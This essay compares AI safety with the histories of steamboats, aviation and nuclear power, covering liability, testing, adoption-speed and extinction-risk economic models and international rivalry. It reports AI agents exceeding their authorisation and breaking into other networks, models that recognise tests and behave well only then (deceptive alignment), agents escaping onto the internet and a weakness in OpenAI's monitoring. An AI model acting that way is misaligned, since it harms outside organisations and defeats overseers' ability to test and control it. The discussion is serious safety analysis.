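OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model is better evidence that safety problems can delay products. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says that OpenAI dropped this plan because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. The account comes from a newspaper report about an internal decision, and OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons.

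An agent that exceeds its authority is a danger to others and also a poor product, because customers would have to check everything it did. OpenAI could sell GPT-6.1 Astra if it knew how to keep the model within its limits. The model resembles the twin-engine airliners that regulators kept close to airports, in that solving the safety problem would directly expand its uses.

Customers kept buying AI despite the incidents. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. Together with the company's earlier figures, this total gives its revenue for each quarter.

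| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth since the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | Not calculated |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | 148% |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | 46% |

Revenue growth slowed sharply in the quarter when most of the incidents became public, and the dollar increase also fell, from $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. The incidents may have contributed, but few companies can more than double their revenue every three months for long, and competitors had also released new models. Customers clearly did not leave en masse, since existing ones were still spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

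These figures can't show what shelving the model cost OpenAI. It was due for release after the end of September, so any lost sales would appear later and in OpenAI's accounts. Anthropic may have gained customers from the delay, as Waymo gained from the closure of Cruise.

Customers also had little direct reason to leave. A firm that uses an AI model to write software loses nothing when the developer's agents break into somebody else's network, so it may keep paying even if it knows about the break-in. Cruise, similarly, lost its permits before its passengers left. If the 2026 incidents lead to a serious backlash against AI companies, it will more likely come from regulators, courts or insurers than from customers.

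## Which differences between AI and earlier technologies matter?

In 2026 companies spent more on AI than ever while AI developers' agents were breaking into other organisations' networks, much as steamboat travel grew while boilers were exploding. But unlike a boiler, an AI system could behave well only while it is being inspected, and an AI disaster could kill everyone. If differences like these are large enough, some of the mechanisms that helped older technologies may not work for AI.

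### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think the lessons of earlier technologies mostly apply to AI. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They expect it to change society greatly, but over decades and under human control.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from the adoption of those products. Methods can improve quickly, but products need testing in real conditions, and people have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around production lines, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

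Safety concerns slow adoption further when mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect competition over AI safety to follow the pattern of earlier industries. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies cut corners because other people bore the consequences, and they stopped when regulation made them bear the consequences themselves. Social media is the exception, because researchers still disagree about what harm its feeds have done, so the companies have lost little. When a car hits someone, people can tell which company made it. Narayanan and Kapoor think some uses of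 AI will resemble cars in this respect and others will resemble social media, and they want separate rules for each sector.

They offer this as a worldview and a middle estimate, not a proof, and they leave out military AI.

### Learning from failures that people survive

The Otis elevator catch failed in 1861, and a better brake followed. After the Comet airliner crashed, other manufacturers built stronger cabins. In both cases, people were still around to learn from the failure.

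*Developing a technology with safety in mind* (Jason Crawford, The Roots of Progress) presents the Wright brothers as a model for developing a dangerous technology. Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot, had lost control and died, so the Wrights worked on control first and flew gliders for years before they added an engine. They sometimes flew a glider from the ground like a kite, and when they rode in one they stayed low over sand. Their rival Samuel Langley had more money and a head start, but he built a powered machine before he could steer it, and it crashed into the water. Control was a safety measure that also made powered flight possible, so this is a good example of safety work lifting a physical limit.

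The Wrights had no adequate theory. They rejected the published tables of aerodynamic data and built a wind tunnel to take their own measurements. Even so, Orville Wright later crashed during a demonstration, killing his passenger. Flying became very safe only after decades of such accidents. Crawford doesn't claim that the Wrights' method transfers directly to AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that it won't work for superhuman AI, meaning AI that is better than people at almost all mental work. Their 2025 book claims that people will lose control of such a system by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). They don't think alignment is impossible. As Adler explains in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they believe people could solve it by trial and error if they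 could fail and try again, as the pioneers of flight did. The argument has three steps:

1. Developers can experiment safely only on systems too weak to overpower people.
2. The first system that is strong enough will differ from all of those, so methods that worked on them may fail.
3. If they do fail, the system may kill everyone or prevent anyone from correcting it.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) supports the second and third steps with examples from space travel. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was fuel vapour that had leaked past a valve during 11 months of weightlessness, which no test on Earth could reproduce. Engineers could correct the Viking 1 lander on Mars by radio until a software update in 1982 accidentally overwrote the program that pointed its antenna,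 which left them unable to undo the mistake.

If the argument is right, fear of backlash and liability can't prevent the worst AI accident. An airline takes care partly because a crash would bring lawsuits and drive away passengers. That threat gives a developer no extra reason for care if the accident would kill everyone who could sue, judge the case or stop buying.

Other alignment researchers, several of them in the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, reply that weaker systems will fail first and that people will learn from those failures. Paul Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments, and Sam Marks thinks AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the question is whether people will learn *enough*.

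The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. Space probes show that such lessons can fall short, but they don't show how often this happens. Viking 1 itself landed safely and worked for six years, so a project without a second chance can succeed. Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman system is built. A serious but survivable accident before then might lead to much stricter rules.

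### When outsiders bear the harm

Buyer trust gives AI companies less reason to invest in safety than it gives airlines. Someone who distrusts an airline can refuse to fly, but a hospital that refuses to use AI can still be the target of an AI-assisted cyberattack.

Suppose a safer AI model costs a firm an extra $1 million a year and prevents $5 million of expected harm, of which only $200,000 would fall on the firm. The firm will choose the cheaper model, although the safer one would leave society $4 million better off. Certifying the safer model doesn't help, because the firm may believe the certificate and still not want to pay to protect other people.

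Technologies have caused external harm before, though. Steamboat boilers exploded at crowded docks, and Cruise lost its permits after its car injured a pedestrian. In the example, the firm would choose the safer model if it had to pay for all the harm it caused. Liability can therefore create much of the incentive for safety that buyer trust can't.

Liability has two limits. First, the victim has to know whom to sue. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user wants it for marketing or fraud, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Second, a company can't pay more than it owns. If there is a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most that amount, so its expected loss is only $100 million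 a year, and it has a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the accident.

Nuclear power offers a partial solution. Governments required reactor operators to carry insurance, capped their liability, and in some cases promised to cover further losses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal to use these arrangements as a precedent for AI. Similar rules for AI would help compensate victims, but a liability cap also reduces a company's incentive to prevent the largest accidents.

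### Tests without a theory of failure

The boiler code of 1915 let an engineer calculate a safe pressure from the strength and thickness of the metal, but nobody can examine a frontier model's parameters and calculate which tasks it can safely do. Yudkowsky argues that even the Chernobyl reactor had a written theory of why it shouldn't explode.

Without a theory, developers have to rely on trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a model does something dangerous less than once in 10,000 tasks, they would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure. That is feasible, but the result applies only to tasks like those tested, and customers keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about tests of ability. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of people taking the American bar exam, which shows very little about whether it could do a lawyer's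 job.

Governments can't usefully limit something that nobody knows how to measure, which makes a common standard much harder to write. Insurers have the same difficulty setting prices.

But steam and flight also began without good tests, and Congress still managed to write a useful steamboat law in 1852. Engineers can also limit the damage a machine does without fully understanding it. Narayanan and Kapoor list several ways to do this with AI:

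- Give a system access only to the files and tools that its task requires.
- Stop it automatically if it crosses a set limit.
- Make its actions reversible where possible.
- Monitor it while it works.

An auditor can check whether a company has such controls, so a standard could start there. It is harder to check that the controls would hold against a very capable system.

### Decades to write the rules

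If frontier AI becomes dangerous within a few years, a common safety standard could arrive too late. American boiler makers got a widely shared code 77 years after the first federal steamboat law. International aviation was quicker. The Paris Convention set some of the first international rules in 1919, the Chicago Convention followed in 1944, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) began work in 1947.

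In September 2026, several people in aviation and technology told The Straits Times that AI could move faster by copying aviation. They suggested globally agreed rules, an international body and national regulators to enforce them. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation wants rigorous testing before companies release high-risk systems, and accident investigations that look for causes instead of blame. Dennis Yap, who runs a start-up in Singapore, proposes that the largest companies pay for most of the testing and small ones have fewer duties.

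Jonathan Zhang, president of the Singapore AI Association, expects global rules within a decade, because people already know they want independent and internationally trusted checks. Knowing this should help them design the institutions, but not decide what to test. Britain already had a system for certifying aircraft when it approved the Comet, but engineers didn't know how to measure the lifespan of its cabin.

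Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be more time than people fear because adoption is slow too. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. People probably use AI far more intensively now, since Anthropic's revenue grew about 14-fold in the year to mid-2026. Hospitals, courts and banks may still adopt it slowly enough for regulators to keep up.

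A more serious objection is that slow adoption protects people only from dangers that come with adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think most dangers do. But some of the 2026 break-ins happened while companies were training or testing their models, before any customer was using them.

### Systems that behave well only when tested

Manufacturers could cheat Underwriters Laboratories by submitting a good sample and then selling a worse product. With AI, the product itself may change its behaviour. Researchers use the term "deceptive alignment" for when a system appears aligned during testing but acts differently once it has enough power.

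Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 90 per cent of tests as tests and behaves well in them. Testers will see one failure in 10,000 tests and think the model is ten times safer than it is. If it recognises every test, they will see no failures, however many tests they run.

Unlike an elevator with a safety catch, an AI agent can also look for ways around its safeguards. This gives buyers less reason to trust a certificate and insurers less reason to base premiums on test results.

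Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard it as an engineering problem. They add that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This is a good argument about clumsy systems, but it doesn't address a system that behaves well in order to get the more important work.

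Their engineering argument is stronger. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, which they can't do with a dishonest manufacturer, and can use other AI systems to look for deception. Safeguards outside the model can also limit the damage if the tests were wrong. Those safeguards need testing too, since reviewers found a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring in 2026.

### How fast should people adopt a technology they can't abandon?

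*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) uses an economic model to study what irreversible harm implies for the speed of adoption. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage they do grows with the technology's power.

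People learn by waiting. The longer they go without a disaster, the less likely it seems that one is coming. A sector should adopt the new technology once:

*G* > *μληL*

Here *G* is the yearly gain from switching, and *L* is the lasting loss if the sector can't switch back after a disaster. *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back.

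In their example, *μ* starts at 20 per cent, *λ* is 5 per cent and *η* is 50 per cent. Their product is 0.5 per cent, so a sector should switch only if one year's gain is worth more than 0.5 per cent of the lasting loss. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8 per cent, and many more sectors meet this condition. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later.

A technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. If the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the new one at 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. At 3.8 per cent, it should take almost 60. Faster growth makes a disaster more damaging, and it also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up relatively little of it.

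In this model, companies adopt the technology too early because they ignore some of the harm to others. A tax on each sector equal to the harm it ignores would fix this. If that's impractical, governments could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people know more.

Safety work that speeds up adoption can be good or bad, depending on what the work changes. Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption can be best if regulation or something else prevents misuse. It can also be best if the work makes it easier to switch back, which lowers *η*. But if a safety measure protects only the buyer, more firms will adopt the technology while each still poses the same danger to outsiders.

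In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster is equally likely to become apparent in any year. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the danger appears only when AI becomes powerful enough, so 20 years without a disaster from weaker systems would be much less reassuring than the model implies. The model also assumes that people learn equally fast whether or not they use the technology, though Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that trying it in a few sectors might teach people more than waiting.

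### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. In his simpler model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g*, perhaps 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it brings a probability *δ* of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as:

*δv* < *g*

*v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans each consume about $40,000 a year and value a year of life at about $250,000, so *v* is about 6. *v* rises as people get richer because they have more to lose and another dollar matters less to them.

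If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, people should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how much people benefit from getting richer. Under log utility, a common assumption, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, so people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling improves life only half as much as the one before, there is a limit to how good wealth can make life, and people should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent.

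At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, people shouldn't use the AI at all under either assumption. If safety work halved this risk, the total risk they should accept would rise from zero to 4 or 33 per cent, depending on the assumption. Jones gives results for yearly risks of 2 and 1 per cent, and the lower two rows follow from his formula.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Total risk worth accepting if every doubling helps equally | Total risk worth accepting if each doubling helps half as much |
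|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 33% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 3% |

In the middle column, safer AI always increases total risk because people use it for so much longer. In the right-hand column, total risk rises at first, then falls once AI is safe enough. As with the miners' lamp, but on a much larger scale, a safety improvement can lead to more total risk. The extra risk is worth taking by the model's standard, but the model assumes that somebody chooses well for everyone. In practice, AI companies make many of the decisions, and people outside them bear most of the risk.

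Medical progress would raise the extinction risk worth accepting from AI. In Jones's fuller model, which limits the benefits of wealth, AI that brings 10 per cent growth justifies a one-off extinction risk of up to 4.9 per cent. If it also halved the normal death rate, it would justify a risk of up to 29 per cent, because people would be risking their lives to gain longer ones.

Jones says he made up the yearly risks to show how the model works. He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, though many would consider extinction much worse. The model also leaves out safety research, and he notes that it may be best to delay AI until research has made it safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses, and his corrected results include cases in which a pause is best.

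Jones's talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025) lists a later paper of his on how much to spend on reducing the risk. The newsletter Platypus Economics explains the reasoning with airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives. That is $1.2 million per life, well below the roughly $10 million that the US government considers worth paying. By the same standard, cutting everyone's risk of death by one percentage point would be worth $100,000 per person. The newsletter concludes that society should spend far more on AI safety, and discloses that Jones now works at Anthropic, though he wrote both papers before he joined. The main uncertainty is whether the spending would work, because no test comparable to a crash test shows how much a safety project reduces the risk of extinction.

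### Rivalry between companies and countries

Even if safety benefits a whole industry, each company may prefer to let its rivals pay for it. Suppose two AI companies can each spend $20 million on safety, and each company's spending increases public trust enough to earn each of them $15 million. If both spend, each gains $10 million. If only one spends, it loses $5 million and its rival gains $15 million. Each company does better by not spending, whatever the other does, so neither spends.

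A government can make competing companies all pay for safety, as Congress did with railway brakes, but no government can make rival countries do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor think countries need such a requirement less, because most accidents harm the country that was careless. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not to build unsafe nuclear power stations, and accidents at power stations turned people at home against the industry. They add that the United States and China compete mainly to develop AI models, not to adopt them recklessly.

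This is convincing for a hospital that uses a bad diagnostic tool. It is much less convincing for an agent that escapes onto the internet or an engineered virus, since neither would stop at a border. Competition over development can also affect safety directly. According to The Straits Times, Donald Trump rejected calls to slow AI down because China might overtake the United States, and China criticised the same calls as fearmongering.

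Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, covering early attempts to control the technology, strategy between rival powers, international agreements and domestic safety rules. In one of them, Stafford and colleagues model a race between rivals and find that investing in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages the rivals to deploy less mature systems sooner. For example, if two countries would each release a system once its risk of disaster fell to 5 per cent, better safety research would bring the release forward and leave the risk at 5 per cent. The danger is greatest when the rivals are closely matched.

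The review also explains why international control is difficult. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance and rejected it. AI is also difficult to inspect, because software is much harder to find and count than uranium. Some researchers would instead track the advanced chips that AI companies need. Chips are tangible and come from few suppliers, but they are harder to detect than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive, and anyone who steals a trained model can copy it.

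Hatz concludes that nuclear history is useful even where AI differs, because it provides concepts and warnings from past failures, and makes ambitious proposals seem less strange. Her sample probably favours this conclusion, since she included only works that drew lessons from nuclear history.

Alan Tan, the aviation lawyer, suggests that the United States and China agree on safeguards first, with a UN treaty and a body like ICAO bringing in other countries later. In Hatz's account, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what they would gain from restraint.
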